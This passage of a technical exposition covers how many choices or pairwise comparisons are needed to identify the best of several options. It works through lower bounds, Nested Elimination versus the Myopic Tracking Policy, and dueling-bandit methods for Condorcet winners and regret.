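The next table gives the lower bound on the expected number of choices at δ = 0.01, using the simplified numerator log(1/δ) − log 2.4. The exact numerator would raise every entry by 21%.

| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 29 | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| p = 0.9 | 673 | 775 | 853 | 905 |
| p = 0.99 | 73,800 | 86,100 | 95,800 | 103,000 |

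The bound barely grows with the number of options. For p = 0.6, it stays below 35 however many options the team adds, and going from nine options to ten raises it by 0.03 choices. For p = 0.9, it levels off at about 930.

This is because the separation condition keeps the leader's share of the full display above 1 − p, even with a thousand options. In the ordinal attraction model, the runner-up gets p times that share, so the leader's margin is more than (1 − p)². So even a team that showed everyone the full set would gain more than (1 − p)² · log(1/p) nats per choice against the closest rival. With p = 0.6, that team's bound is below 46 choices, and also using smaller sets lowers it to 35. Each added option also ranks below all the earlier ones, so it is easier to rule out.

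The number of choices needed can instead grow in proportion to K if any number of options can be close behind the leader, as Saha and Gopalan found for a broad family of models in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020). It also grows roughly in proportion to K when the goal is the full ordering, or when the team can only show pairs. Even when the goal is only the top option, the early search for contenders, which the bound leaves out, takes longer as K grows.

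When p is close to 1, the leader's share of the full display is close to 1/K, so a floor of 1 − p offers little protection. The bound still grows slowly, because the gaps between neighbours add up. Option 10 sits nine steps below the leader, and the evidence against it is correspondingly stronger. For p near 1, c_k is approximately (1 − p)² · k(k − 1)/2. The sum in the closed form then simplifies, and for small δ the bound becomes

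E[τ] ≳ (3 − 2/K) · log(1/δ)/(1 − p)².

The factor 3 − 2/K is 2 for two options and approaches 3 as K grows. The bound on the number of choices needed to find the best of any number of options is therefore at most 50% higher than the bound for two. This limit holds for every p, but the approximation is good only when p is near 1. For ten options, the approximation is 1.4% too high at p = 0.99 and 15% too high at p = 0.9.

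The bound is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − p)², so halving the gap 1 − p roughly quadruples the size of the study. Study size therefore depends much more on p than on K. At p = 0.99, testing ten designs instead of five changes the bound by less than 8%, while raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than 100.

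## Running the study: what to show, when to drop an option and when to stop

With ten designs, the best mix shows only the top two to nearly half of the visitors, but the team doesn't know the top two in advance, so it has to find them while scheduling the displays. Two published procedures do this for p-separable choices. Both match the worst-case bound as δ approaches zero, but they need very different amounts of computing and, at realistic values of δ, very different numbers of visitors.

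### Re-estimating the ordering after every choice

Feng, Caldentey and Ryan proposed the *Myopic Tracking Policy*. It starts from a random guess at the ordering. After each pick it

1. finds the ordering that best explains all the picks so far, assuming that they follow the ordinal attraction model;
2. compares this ordering with the best one that has a different top option, and stops if the log-likelihood ratio between them has reached a threshold;
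3. otherwise draws the next display set at random, treating the estimated ordering as correct.

Feng and colleagues describe the draw as roughly alternating between the full set and a pair. Yang and Feng explain that the policy is meant to match its draws to the optimal mix.

The first step takes the most computation. Under ordinal attraction, each displayed option that an ordering places above the one picked multiplies the likelihood of that pick by p, so the best ordering has the fewest such contradictions across all picks. Ten designs have over 3.6 million orderings, and the policy shows different sets as its estimate changes, so counting votes isn't enough to find the best one. The policy has to solve an integer program, which is an optimisation over yes-or-no variables, and then a second one for the comparison in step 2.

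In their simulations of the policy, Yang and Feng set the threshold at log(1/δ) + log((K−1)(K−1)!). Here (K−1)(K−1)! is the number of orderings with a different top option, any of which might fit the choices well by chance. For ten designs and δ = 0.01, the threshold is 19.6 nats, of which the second term contributes 15.0. Even at the best possible rate for the hardest population with p = 0.6, reaching it takes about 182 choices.

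### Dropping options as the votes come in

Yang and Feng's *Nested Elimination* shows all the remaining options, counts each pick as a vote, and drops the option with the fewest votes when the others are far enough ahead of it. Votes accumulate from the start of the study, regardless of which other options were on display. The procedure never estimates a full ordering by optimisation.

```
active = all K options
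votes = 0 for every option

while active has more than one option:
    show active to the next person
    add 1 to the votes of the option picked
    while active has more than one option:
        n    = number of active options
        last = active option with the fewest votes
        lead = votes of the other active options, added up,
               minus (n - 1) * votes of last
        if lead >= M: drop last
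        otherwise:    leave this inner loop

name the remaining option
```

The only setting is the threshold

M = (log(1/δ) + log(2^(K−1) − 1)) / log(1/p),

which the team rounds up to a whole number. A larger M makes the study longer and mistakes rarer.

Suppose a retailer has three designs, assumes p = 0.6 and accepts a 10% probability of failure. The formula gives 6.66, which rounds up to M = 7. The table shows one possible study.

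| Visitors so far | Displayed set | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Lead over last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | {A, B, C} | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | {A, B, C} | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 13 | {A, B, C} | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 16 | {A, B, C} | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7, so drop C |
| 24 | {A, B} | 12 | 9 | | 3 |
| 32 | {A, B} | 18 | 11 | | 7, so name A |

After twelve visitors, design C is one vote away from elimination. The thirteenth visitor picks C, which reduces A and B's lead by two because their combined votes are compared with twice C's votes. After sixteen visitors, C is eliminated and A is three votes ahead of B. The retailer keeps those votes, so A needs to extend its lead by only four more.

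The lead can rise by at most one per visitor, so no option can drop out before visitor M. If the first seven visitors had all picked A, the study would have ended at the seventh, with B and C dropping out together. Options tied for last place always drop out together, so the rule never needs a tie-break.

Elimination is final, which is safe only if the options rank in the same order in every display set. In a divided population, an option that would win every pairwise comparison can be eliminated when all the options are shown together.

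### What a lead of M means

In the ordinal attraction model, the lead measures the evidence against the last-placed option really being first. Each unit of lead is log(1/p) nats of evidence, the same unit used for the scores behind the lower bound. At p = 0.6, a lead of seven means the picks are 1/0.6^7 ≈ 36 times as likely under the ordering given by the vote counts as under the best-fitting ordering that puts the last-placed option first.

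Each elimination is a version of Wald's sequential test. Yang and Feng also show that the procedure can avoid integer programs, because when the display sets only shrink in this way, sorting the remaining options by votes gives the most likely ordering under the ordinal attraction model.

The test checks whether the last-placed option could be first, not whether it is really last. Yang and Feng point out that waiting until the team is almost certain that C is worse than B would be too cautious, because it would use visitors to order the losers and would depart from the optimal mix.

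### Why the guarantee holds in every p-separable population

The 36-to-1 ratio assumes ordinal attraction, but the guarantee doesn't. Yang and Feng prove it with an argument that resembles tracking a gambler's fortune.

Suppose A is the best design, and imagine a gambler who bets on B and C together against A. The gambler starts with one dollar. Each pick of B or C multiplies the fortune by 1/p, and each pick of A multiplies it by p². With p = 0.6, separation guarantees A at least 51.0% of the picks from all three designs. In the least favourable case, the average multiplier is

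0.490 × 1.667 + 0.510 × 0.36 = 1.

If A's share is larger, the average multiplier is below 1. The gambler's expected fortune therefore never rises above one dollar. To eliminate A while both B and C remain, the study needs B's and C's combined votes to exceed twice A's by seven. The gambler would then have $36, and someone whose expected fortune never exceeds one dollar can reach $36 with probability at most 1/36, or 2.8%. (Probabilists call such a fortune a supermartingale.)

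Two more gamblers cover the remaining ways to lose A. One bets on B alone and the other on C alone, and neither gambler's fortune changes when a visitor picks the third design. Each of the three gamblers has at most a 2.8% chance of success, so the total chance of error is at most 8.4%, within the 10% the retailer accepts.

With K options, we need one gambler for each non-empty group of the other K − 1 options. There are 2^(K−1) − 1 such groups, so the error probability is at most (2^(K−1) − 1)·p^M. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for M gives the formula for the threshold.

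The length of the study depends on how quickly the leads grow on average. While the retailer shows all three designs in the hardest population, the lead over C grows by an average of 0.449 votes per visitor, so a lead of seven takes about 15.6 visitors. By then A is on average 3.2 votes ahead of B. In the final pair A gains an average of 0.25 votes per visitor, so the remaining 3.8 votes take another 15.3 visitors. The total is about 31 visitors, close to the 32 in the example. If the retailer reset the votes after eliminating C, the final pair alone would take 28 visitors.

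### How far the procedure is from the bound

For ten designs with p = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 21.2, so M is 22. The study then takes an average of about 104 choices in the hardest population, about three times the lower bound of 35. The next table compares the average with the lower bound for other settings, also at δ = 0.01. The averages in the table omit a small correction that vanishes as M grows.

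| p | K | M | Average choices, hardest population | Of these, due to log(2^(K−1) − 1) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 15 | 70 | 25 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 22 | 104 | 58 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 29 | 138 | 90 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 70 | 1,690 | 620 | 853 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 103 | 2,630 | 1,510 | 905 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 136 | 3,530 | 2,390 | 919 |

Most of the gap comes from the allowance for all the groups that might overtake the best option. For ten designs and p = 0.6, that allowance accounts for 58 of the 69 extra choices. Simplifying the lower bound with log 2.4 accounts for another 8, and rounding M up for nearly 4. The allowance grows by about log 2 with each extra option, which adds six or seven choices at p = 0.6, while the lower bound hardly changes.

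The allowance doesn't depend on δ, so it becomes a smaller share of the total when the team demands more certainty. At a failure probability of one in a million, the same ten-design study takes about 190 choices, and the bound is 120. Nested Elimination is optimal in the sense that, in the hardest population, the gap between its number of choices and the bound stays below a constant as δ shrinks. Under the known guarantee for the Myopic Tracking Policy, the gap can keep growing, but only more slowly than log(1/δ).

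Some of the gap probably reflects work that any procedure would have to do, since the lower bound leaves out most of the search for contenders. Some also comes from a loose step in the proof, which adds up the gamblers' chances as if all 511 groups were equally dangerous. In the hardest population, while all ten designs are on display, only nine groups reach the limit: the second-ranked design alone, the second and third together, and so on up to all nine rivals. If only those nine mattered, M would be 14 and the study would average about 66 choices, but Yang and Feng's proof doesn't cover so low a threshold. They show that the factor p^M is the right one, so any improvement has to come from the number that multiplies it.

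A team could also look for a smaller M by simulating the study many times. This would show how often the rule errs in the simulated populations, but wouldn't guarantee its error rate in other populations.

In easier populations the procedure finishes sooner without changing its settings. Suppose there are two designs, p = 0.6, and the team stops at a lead of nine. If 80% of visitors prefer A rather than 62.5%, the lead grows by an average of 0.6 per visitor instead of 0.25, and the average study takes 15 comparisons instead of 35. The procedure still isn't optimal for that population, and for very small δ it takes about 23% more comparisons than the bound, because it weights each pick as if the split were 62.5 to 37.5.

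### What the simulations found

Yang and Feng compared the two procedures on simulated visitors whose choices followed the ordinal attraction model, using 5, 10 and 15 options and p = 0.6 and 0.9. They averaged 512 simulated studies for each setting. Nested Elimination needed fewer choices at every failure probability they tried, and its advantage was most noticeable at moderate ones. Its error rate was consistently below the target, as expected with a cautious threshold.

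The difference in computing time was larger. These are the average processor times for one complete study at δ = 0.01, in seconds.

| K | Nested Elimination, p = 0.6 | Myopic Tracking, p = 0.6 | Nested Elimination, p = 0.9 | Myopic Tracking, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0035 | 0.90 | 0.077 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 3.5 | 0.13 | 108 |
| 15 | 0.0064 | 14 | 0.14 | 401 |

The Myopic Tracking Policy, though slower, would still be fast enough for a live survey of this size. With 15 options and p = 0.9, it needs at least about 8,000 choices to reach its threshold, so its 401 seconds of processor time come to about a twentieth of a second per visitor. The difference in speed matters more when the team simulates the study to plan it. Running 512 simulations takes about 70 seconds of processor time with Nested Elimination and 57 hours with the Myopic Tracking Policy. The gap also grows with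 the number of options. At p = 0.9, the Myopic Tracking Policy takes about 300 times as long as Nested Elimination with 5 options and 2,900 times as long with 15.

Yang and Feng also simulated two less artificial populations, one based on 823 people's rankings of four films in the Netflix Prize data and the other on 143 rankings of eight candidate logos for Debian, a free operating system. According to *Nested Elimination*, the conference version of the paper, they treated the top item in each ranking as that person's choice, fitted a Plackett-Luce model, and simulated visitors from it. Both fitted populations are p-separable with p = 0.9. Nested Elimination again needed fewer choices at every δ.

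These two tests show that the advantage isn't limited to the hardest population. They provide little evidence of how real people respond when the displayed set changes, because the simulated visitors follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and so keep the same ordering in every set.

### Choosing p

The threshold depends on p, which the team doesn't know. Setting it too high wastes visitors, while setting it too low invalidates the guarantee.

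With five designs, δ = 0.01 and a population that follows the ordinal attraction model with p = 0.6, a team that assumes p = 0.9 uses M = 70 instead of 15. The average study then takes about 326 choices instead of 70, and the probability of error is far smaller than needed. The study would take much longer, 1,690 choices, if p really were 0.9. For a given population, the length is proportional to M, which grows roughly like 1/(1 − p) when the assumed p is close to 1. Halving the assumed gap 1 − p therefore about doubles the length of the study, or quadruples it if the population really is that noisy.

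Now suppose that a team with two designs assumes p = 0.6 and stops at a lead of nine, which should keep the error probability at 1%. (The general formula gives ten, because it uses a slightly looser bound on the error.) If the true p is 0.9, the better design gets only 52.6% of the picks, and the team names the wrong one with probability

0.9^9/(1 + 0.9^9) = 28%.

Such a study also takes 75 comparisons on average instead of 35, so an unexpectedly long study may mean that p is too low. This is only weak evidence, because the number of comparisons varies a lot even when p is right.

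Whether the 28% matters depends on the purpose of the study. Since 47% of visitors prefer the wrong design, a retailer who doesn't care about a 53–47 split can reasonably treat p as the closest contest worth resolving. If the two designs are exactly tied, the study still ends, after 81 comparisons on average, and the winner is picked at random. Treating p this way is less safe with more than two options, because the proof doesn't rule out a clearly inferior third option winning when the top two are closer than p allows.

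Near-ties below the top option are less of a problem, because the gamblers' argument compares only the best option with groups of others. It requires that, for every n, the n strongest rivals in any display set together receive at most q + q² + … + q^n times the leader's share, where q is the value the team uses in the threshold. Suppose designs B and C are tied, and each gets 60% as many picks as A. No p below 1 separates B from C, but q = 0.705 satisfies the condition, since 0.705 + 0.705² is just over 1.2. Using this q raises M from 7 to 10 in the three-design example, and the guarantee about naming A still holds.

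A pilot can estimate this q. It should show the full set to some people and smaller sets of the apparent leaders to others, because the ratios in one set don't determine those in another. The team compares the leader's share with those of its closest rivals in each set, then uses a cautious upper limit for q instead of the best estimate.

Obtaining such a limit takes many choices. If 200 people compare the two leading designs and split 125 to 75, the estimated ratio is 0.6, but the 95% upper limit is about 0.76. For the five-design study, that limit gives M = 27 and an average of 126 further choices. The pilot and the study together then average 326 choices, the same as assuming 0.9 with no pilot. A pilot of 48 people with the same percentages gives a limit of 0.96, which is worse than assuming 0.9. The limit may also be too low, and if this happens 5% of the time, the overall failure probability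 can be as high as δ + 5%. Results from earlier studies of similar products, when they exist, can serve as a guide without requiring new choices.

### Unknown p and fixed budgets

Yang and Feng leave open how to design a procedure that works without a bound on p. No fixed threshold M is enough, because with two designs the probability of error approaches one half as p approaches 1, however large M is. The required lead would have to grow during the study, slightly faster than the square root of the number of picks. With larger display sets, the team would also have to decide when to eliminate an option without knowing how much evidence each vote provides.

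They also leave open the case of a fixed budget, where the number of visitors is set in advance and the team wants the smallest possible error. Nested Elimination controls the error and lets the length vary. For two designs with p = 0.6 and a required lead of nine, the average is 35 comparisons, but about 7% of studies need more than twice that. A team with a hard limit should therefore plan for well above the average. If it reaches the limit first, it can still name the option with the most votes, but the error guarantee set by δ no longer holds.

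## When only pairs can be shown: noisy comparisons and dueling bandits

Few people will read ten long answers before picking one, and a wine taster can judge only a few glasses at a time, so teams working with options like these often show two at once. Feng and colleagues' framework for display sets still applies, except that the team now divides its displays among the K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

### One test for each losing option

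In the hardest p-separable population, every comparison has the same error rate e. Rival j moves option j to first place and keeps the others in order, so it changes the probabilities only for pairs that match j against a better option. Each comparison of such a pair gives d nats of evidence against the rival, and all other comparisons give none.

Let α_j be the share of comparisons that match j against a better option, so that evidence against rival j builds up at α_j · d nats per comparison. Every comparison has exactly one worse option, so the shares α_2, …, α_K sum to 1 and the smallest is at most 1/(K − 1). Equal shares reach that value, which gives

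I* (pairs only) = d/(K − 1).

No other rival is closer. Any p-separable rival with option j first has to reverse all of j's defeats and give j at least a 1 − e chance of winning each one, so each of those comparisons is worth at least d. In other p-separable populations the defeats are at least as clear, so none of them has a lower rate.

In effect, the team splits its choices among K − 1 separate tests. Each comparison counts against only one option, while a pick from the full set can count against several weak options at once. The table gives the lower bound on the expected number of choices at δ = 0.01, using the same simplified numerator as before.

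| K | Pairs only, p = 0.6 | Any display set, p = 0.6 | Pairs only, p = 0.9 | Any display set, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 29 | 673 | 673 |
| 3 | 58 | 32 | 1,345 | 775 |
| 5 | 117 | 34 | 2,690 | 853 |
| 10 | 263 | 35 | 6,050 | 905 |

These figures are for the worst case that p allows, in the limit of small δ. That case is especially unfavorable to pairs because the best design is as hard to tell from the tenth as from the second. If choices instead follow a Plackett-Luce model in which each weight is 0.6 times the one before, the best of ten designs beats the last 99% of the time, and the pairs-only bound falls from 263 to just over 80. The bound for free display sets is still at most 35. A team whose weak options lose clearly to the leader gives up much less by showing pairs than the table suggests.

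### Finding a maximum with unreliable comparisons

Without noise, nine comparisons find the best of ten designs. The team compares two designs, then compares the winner with the next design, and so on. With noise, the team can replace each comparison with Wald's sequential test. The best design may have to win all nine tests, so the simplest safe choice is to allow each test an error probability of δ/9. For p = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, each test then requires a lead of 14 and takes 56 comparisons on average, or 503 in total. If the team shuffles the designs first, the best one is in 5.4 tests on average, so a lead of 13 is enough and the total drops to 467. Nested Elimination, which can show larger sets, averages about 104 choices in the same population.

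Splitting δ among the tests makes the total grow like K log(K/δ). In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) proved that finding a maximum requires on the order of K log(1/δ) comparisons, without the extra log K, although sorting the whole list does require that factor.

One of their methods is a knockout tournament, like the NBA championship. Each pair of designs is compared once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on, with the winner of each pair advancing. Half the designs drop out in each round, so the longer matches come when few are left, and the total never exceeds three comparisons per design. With eight designs and e = 0.375, this takes 15 comparisons and finds the best design 31% of the time, against 12.5% for a random guess. Multiplying the number of comparisons in every round by a constant times log(1/δ)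 reduces the failure probability to δ. The best design's chance of losing then shrinks so fast from round to round that the sum over all rounds stays small however many designs enter. The guarantee also holds if some comparisons are more reliable than others, as long as none falls below the assumed accuracy.

The 1994 result left the constant open. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, found it: as δ goes to zero, the best possible expected number of comparisons is

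K log(1/δ)/d,

up to a factor that approaches 1 as K grows. This matches the pairs-only rate, since K and K − 1 are nearly equal when K is large. Their method has four steps.

1. Put each option into a small random sample with probability 1/log K.
2. Run a tournament within the sample to find a strong option.
3. Compare every option outside the sample with that strong option, using Wald's test with error probability δ, and keep those that beat it.
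4. Run a final tournament among the strong option and the ones kept.

Step 3 uses almost all the comparisons. Each of its tests can use the full δ, because only throwing out the best option there can make the algorithm fail. A weak option that survives by luck just makes the final tournament a little longer. Each of the two tournaments can also fail with probability δ, so the total failure probability is at most 3δ. A team can therefore set δ to a third of its target failure probability, which hardly changes log(1/δ) when δ is small.

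The proof that no method can do better uses the same rivals as above. Suppose a study makes m comparisons on average. For at least one of the K − 1 losing options, at most m/(K − 1) of these match it against a better option. If that option were first instead, the data would look so similar to the original data that the study must err in one of the two cases with probability at least ¼ exp(−md/(K − 1)). For ten designs with p = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, this bound requires at least 227 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 263 in the table because the proof uses a looser inequality.

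Feige and colleagues' lower bound divided by log((1 − e)/e), the evidence in a single pick, instead of by the average gain d. This made the bound too low by a factor of 4 at p = 0.6 and 19 at p = 0.9.

The exact constant is of limited use to a small study. With ten designs, a sampling probability of 1/log K is 43%, so the sample that is meant to be small would contain about four of them, and the two tournaments would take many comparisons. A chain of Wald tests is simpler and may well need fewer.

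For moderate δ, a companion paper gives a more complete picture. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, showed that the best expected number of comparisons is within a constant factor of

K/(1 − H(e)) + K log(1/δ)/d,

where H(e) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The first term doesn't depend on δ and covers the search that the small-δ bound leaves out. Both terms are proportional to K. Unless comparisons are almost free of noise, the small-δ bound for pairs is therefore too low by at most a constant factor. The bound for free display sets is less reliable in this respect, because it hardly grows with K while the search does.

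The companion paper also shows that if a team fixes every pair in advance, the number of comparisons it needs grows at least as fast as K². The hardest alternative ranking to rule out swaps the top two options, and only direct comparisons between those two provide evidence against it. The team doesn't know in advance which two they are, so it has to give every pair an equal share of the comparisons. With ten designs there are 45 pairs, so the information rate falls to d/45 and the lower bound at p = 0.6 rises from 263 comparisons to 1,314, even if the team can still decide when to stop.

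### Dueling bandits and the gaps between options

Machine-learning researchers study the same kind of data under the name *dueling bandits*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain results. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one wins.

A *preference matrix* describes the population. Its entry q_ij is the probability that option i beats option j, so q_ij + q_ji = 1. The *gap* Δ_ij = q_ij − 1/2 measures how far the contest is from an even split. If 62.5% of people prefer i to j, the gap is 0.125. For small gaps, d is close to 8Δ², which is why the formulas in this literature contain squared gaps.

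Most of this work assumes only that a *Condorcet winner* exists, meaning an option that beats each other option in more than half of their comparisons. The remaining options may beat one another in a cycle, so there may be no full ordering.

Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits*, proved a lower bound that depends on the whole matrix (the paper also covers larger display sets). Suppose the team knows a floor below which no gap falls. For each option i other than the winner, find the opponent that beats it most heavily, and let d_i be the pairwise information in that contest. The expected number of comparisons is then at least

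(log(1/δ) − log 2.4) · Σ 1/d_i.

If all gaps are equal, this is the pairs-only bound in the table, but under weaker assumptions. The reasoning is also the same. For option i to be the winner instead, it would have to win every contest it actually loses.

In terms of gaps, the bound is on the order of log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δ_i², where Δ_i is the margin of option i's worst defeat. If the team doesn't know a floor, the bound for small gaps is about four times as high, for the same reason that a study of two designs takes longer when p is unknown. *Ranking-and-Selection with Multiple Correct Answers and Non-Answerable Estimates* (2026) treats Condorcet winners in the same max-min form as I*, with each rival hypothesis making a different option the Condorcet winner.

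Matching this rate without knowing the gaps is possible under stronger assumptions. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, assumed a strict ordering in which gaps grow with distance: if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as clearly as A beats B or B beats C. They also assumed that the gap between A and C is at most the sum of the other two. Bradley-Terry choices satisfy both conditions. Their method finds the best option with a number of comparisons of the order of

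Σ (1/Δ_i²) · (log(1/δ) + log log(1/Δ_i)),

where Δ_i is now the gap between option i and the best one. Under the first condition this is also option i's heaviest defeat. The log log term is the cost of not knowing in advance how close the contests are. It grows very slowly, but the constants that these formulas leave out can be large.

Haddenhorst and colleagues simulated random preference matrices for ten options in which every contest was at least 60–40, with δ set to 5%. Their own method, which did not use this floor, averaged 14,334 comparisons and never named the wrong option in 100 runs. The best competing method without the floor needed 16,956. If a team knew that every contest was at least 60–40, a chain of nine Wald tests would average at most about 580 comparisons and still meet the 5% error limit, even with cycles among the losers. Part of the difference is the fourfold increase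 in comparisons when the floor is unknown. Much of the rest comes from cautious confidence intervals, as the absence of errors suggests. A small study can therefore save far more comparisons by using a credible floor on the gaps than by choosing a method with a better rate of growth.

### Ruling out an option through a third one

The lower bound uses each option's largest defeat, which may be by an option other than the winner. Suppose design A beats B by 51 to 49, while A beats C and C beats B, both by 75 to 25. If no minimum gap is assumed and δ = 0.01, ruling out B by comparing it with A takes at least 18,600 comparisons. Comparing B with C instead takes about 29, and this is enough to rule out B because a Condorcet winner can't lose to any option. After another 29 comparisons to rule out C, the team can name A without showing that A beats B.

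This shortcut is valid only if a Condorcet winner exists. If none does, such a study can still report one. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021), in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits*, address this problem by combining identification of the winner with a test of whether one exists.

The team also has to find C. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, worked out how many comparisons this search takes. Suppose s of the K options beat option i by a gap of at least Δ. A randomly chosen opponent is one of them with probability about s/K, so the team has to try about K/s opponents and give each about 1/Δ² comparisons. Once it has found a strong opponent, confirming the defeat takes about log(1/δ)/Δ² more comparisons. The team can shorten the search by settling for a more common, moderate defeat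 instead of the heaviest one, but confirming it then takes more comparisons.

In this example, the winner among 100 designs beats each of the others by only 52 to 48. The totals below are for δ = 0.01 and leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

- Checking every design against the winner takes about 1.1 million comparisons.
- If exactly one other design beats each loser by 75 to 25, searching for that opponent and confirming the defeat takes about 173,000.
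- If ten designs beat each loser by that margin, the total falls to about 24,000.

In the middle case, only about 7,000 of the 173,000 comparisons are used to confirm the defeats. The small-δ bound includes these but not the comparisons used in the search.

Saad and colleagues' method works without prior knowledge of which case applies. In each round, it searches all K options, including those already eliminated, for a strong opponent to each remaining option. It also estimates how each remaining option does in its weaker matchups with the others that remain. It combines both results into a score and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. At the end, the evidence is sufficient if the surviving option clearly beats all the others or if the dropped options had clearly negative scores. Otherwise, the method doubles the budget and starts again.

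They also proved that the search is unavoidable. For any preference matrix without ties, rearranging the entries can make the heavy defeats so hard to find that no method beats this trade-off by more than logarithmic factors. When the winner is every loser's strongest opponent, as in Ren and colleagues' setting, comparisons with third options don't help, and the direct checks are already optimal.

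Saad and colleagues' formulas give a number of comparisons that the study exceeds with probability at most δ. When δ is very small, this number can be up to K times the expected number, because an unlucky search for an opponent may settle on an uninformative one. This happens too rarely to affect the average much, but a team that wants to be nearly certain of finishing within its budget has to make the search reliable.

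In simulations with 64 options and δ = 0.1, the new method needed fewer comparisons than one that checks only contests with the winner. An older method that searches for strong opponents and then verifies the result was sometimes competitive at this size, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster as the number of options rose from 100 to 900. Saad and colleagues scaled down the constants of all three methods because the theoretical ones are very conservative.

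### A tournament arranged on a tree

Wang and Ding (2026) proposed a simpler method in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* that returns to the tournament. It assumes that a Condorcet winner exists and that no two options are tied. It allows cycles among the losers and doesn't require knowing the gaps.

The team starts with any design as the champion and divides the others into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on. With eight designs, the champion first meets a single design, then the winner of a two-design knockout, and finally the winner of a four-design knockout. Half of the allowed error is divided among the knockouts in proportion to block size, and the other half is divided equally among the champion's matches. Most designs are in the large blocks, where the tests can be least strict, so the average number of comparisons per design doesn't grow with K.

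The best design is either the starting champion or a member of exactly one block. It gets through if it wins its own matches, so mistakes between two losers do no harm and the losers don't have to follow any ordering. The expected number of comparisons is at most of the order of

(K/Δ²) · (log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)),

where Δ is the smallest gap between any two options.

This use of the smallest gap is the method's main weakness. If two poor designs are almost tied, the team can use most of its comparisons on a match whose result doesn't matter. In simulations where the winner's gap stayed at 0.30, halving the smallest gap among the losers multiplied the number of comparisons by about 4.6. In a p-separable population this increase is limited, because p sets a minimum gap for every pair.

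A team that knows a lower bound g on the best design's gaps can avoid the problem by capping every test at log(4/η)/(2g²) comparisons, where η is the error allowed in that test. With g = 0.125 and η = 0.01, the cap is 192. If neither design is clearly ahead by then, the one with more wins advances. The cap limits the length of matches between other designs, and matches that involve the best design are still decided correctly with probability at least 1 − η.

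When the only goal was to find the winner, the tree took 10% to 20% more comparisons in Wang and Ding's simulations than a balanced knockout with the same pairwise test. They accepted this because they wanted to use the same first stage for two other goals, which concern regret.

### Why log T is not a stopping time

Many dueling-bandit papers measure *regret* instead of the number of comparisons. A retailer that tests designs on real customers loses sales whenever it shows a poor one, so it may care more about those losses than about when the test ends. Wang and Ding use two versions of regret. Under *weak regret*, a round adds no regret if either displayed option is the Condorcet winner, and one unit otherwise. Under *strong regret*, a round adds no regret only if the learner pairs the winner with itself, a comparison that gives no new information.

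Weak regret leaves out many of the comparisons that a study has to run. Once the champion is the best design, further matches against challengers add no weak regret. Wang and Ding's method keeps its expected total weak regret finite even if it runs forever, and the bound doesn't contain δ. But those further matches provide the evidence that the champion is best. In the hardest ten-design population with p = 0.6, a study needs at least 263 comparisons on average to name the winner with 99% confidence, and all of them could have zero weak regret.

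Strong regret counts every comparison between two different options, and for good methods it grows in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds. The logarithm arises because a longer run requires more confidence in the chosen winner. A learner that commits to the wrong option can lose up to T units, so it must reduce the probability of that mistake to about 1/T. Wang and Ding's method for a known number of rounds identifies the winner with failure probability 1/(T + 1), then pairs that option with itself until the end.

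So log T takes the place of log(1/δ), and δ now depends on how long the system will run. For a million rounds, δ is about one in a million, which raises the lower bound for the same ten designs from 263 comparisons to 912, even if the team would have accepted 99% confidence.

When T is unknown, the learner has no natural stopping point. Wang and Ding's version for this case alternates between identifying the winner again, with more confidence each time, and showing it for longer and longer stretches. In simulations of a million rounds, the first identification was right in every run, and the later ones confirmed it.

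Many papers also weight regret by the size of the gap, so showing a runner-up that loses to the top option by 51 to 49 adds almost no regret. The learner can then have low regret for a long time without knowing which of the two is better. A team that must name the exact winner has to settle that comparison, unless some other option clearly beats the runner-up and so rules it out.

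## When larger display sets save observations and when they do not

In the hardest p-separable population with p = 0.6, the bound for ten designs is 263 choices if only pairs can be shown and 35 if any set can be shown. Adding more designs barely raises the second bound. By contrast, Saha and Gopalan's worst-case rate for finding a nearly best option under Plackett-Luce is (K/ε²) log(1/δ) whether each person sees two options or all K.

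Both results are correct, but they apply to different populations. Large display sets save many observations when most options are clearly weaker than the leader, but few when many options are almost as strong.

### Many options just below the leader

Here, an option is *ε-best* if it would beat the top option with probability above 1/2 − ε. Under Plackett-Luce, this means its weight is more than (1/2 − ε)/(1/2 + ε) times the top option's weight.

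Saha and Gopalan's hard case has one leader and K − 1 tied runners-up exactly at the limit. With ε = 0.125, the leader has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0.6, so the leader is the only acceptable answer. For each runner-up a, there is a rival hypothesis in which a's weight rises to 1/0.6 = 1.67 and the other weights stay the same, so that a becomes the only acceptable answer. Let R be the ratio 1/0.6. The proof uses the same change of measure as the bound for I*:

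1. A display set without a gives no evidence against a's rival, because none of the weights in it change.
2. In a set of k options that includes a, one pick gives at most (R − 1/R)²/k nats against a's rival. The division by k arises because people pick a only about one time in k.
3. The set contains at most k runners-up, so the evidence from one pick, added up over all the rivals, is at most (R − 1/R)². The set size has cancelled out.
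4. The guarantee requires at least log(1/(2.4δ)) nats against each of the K − 1 rivals.

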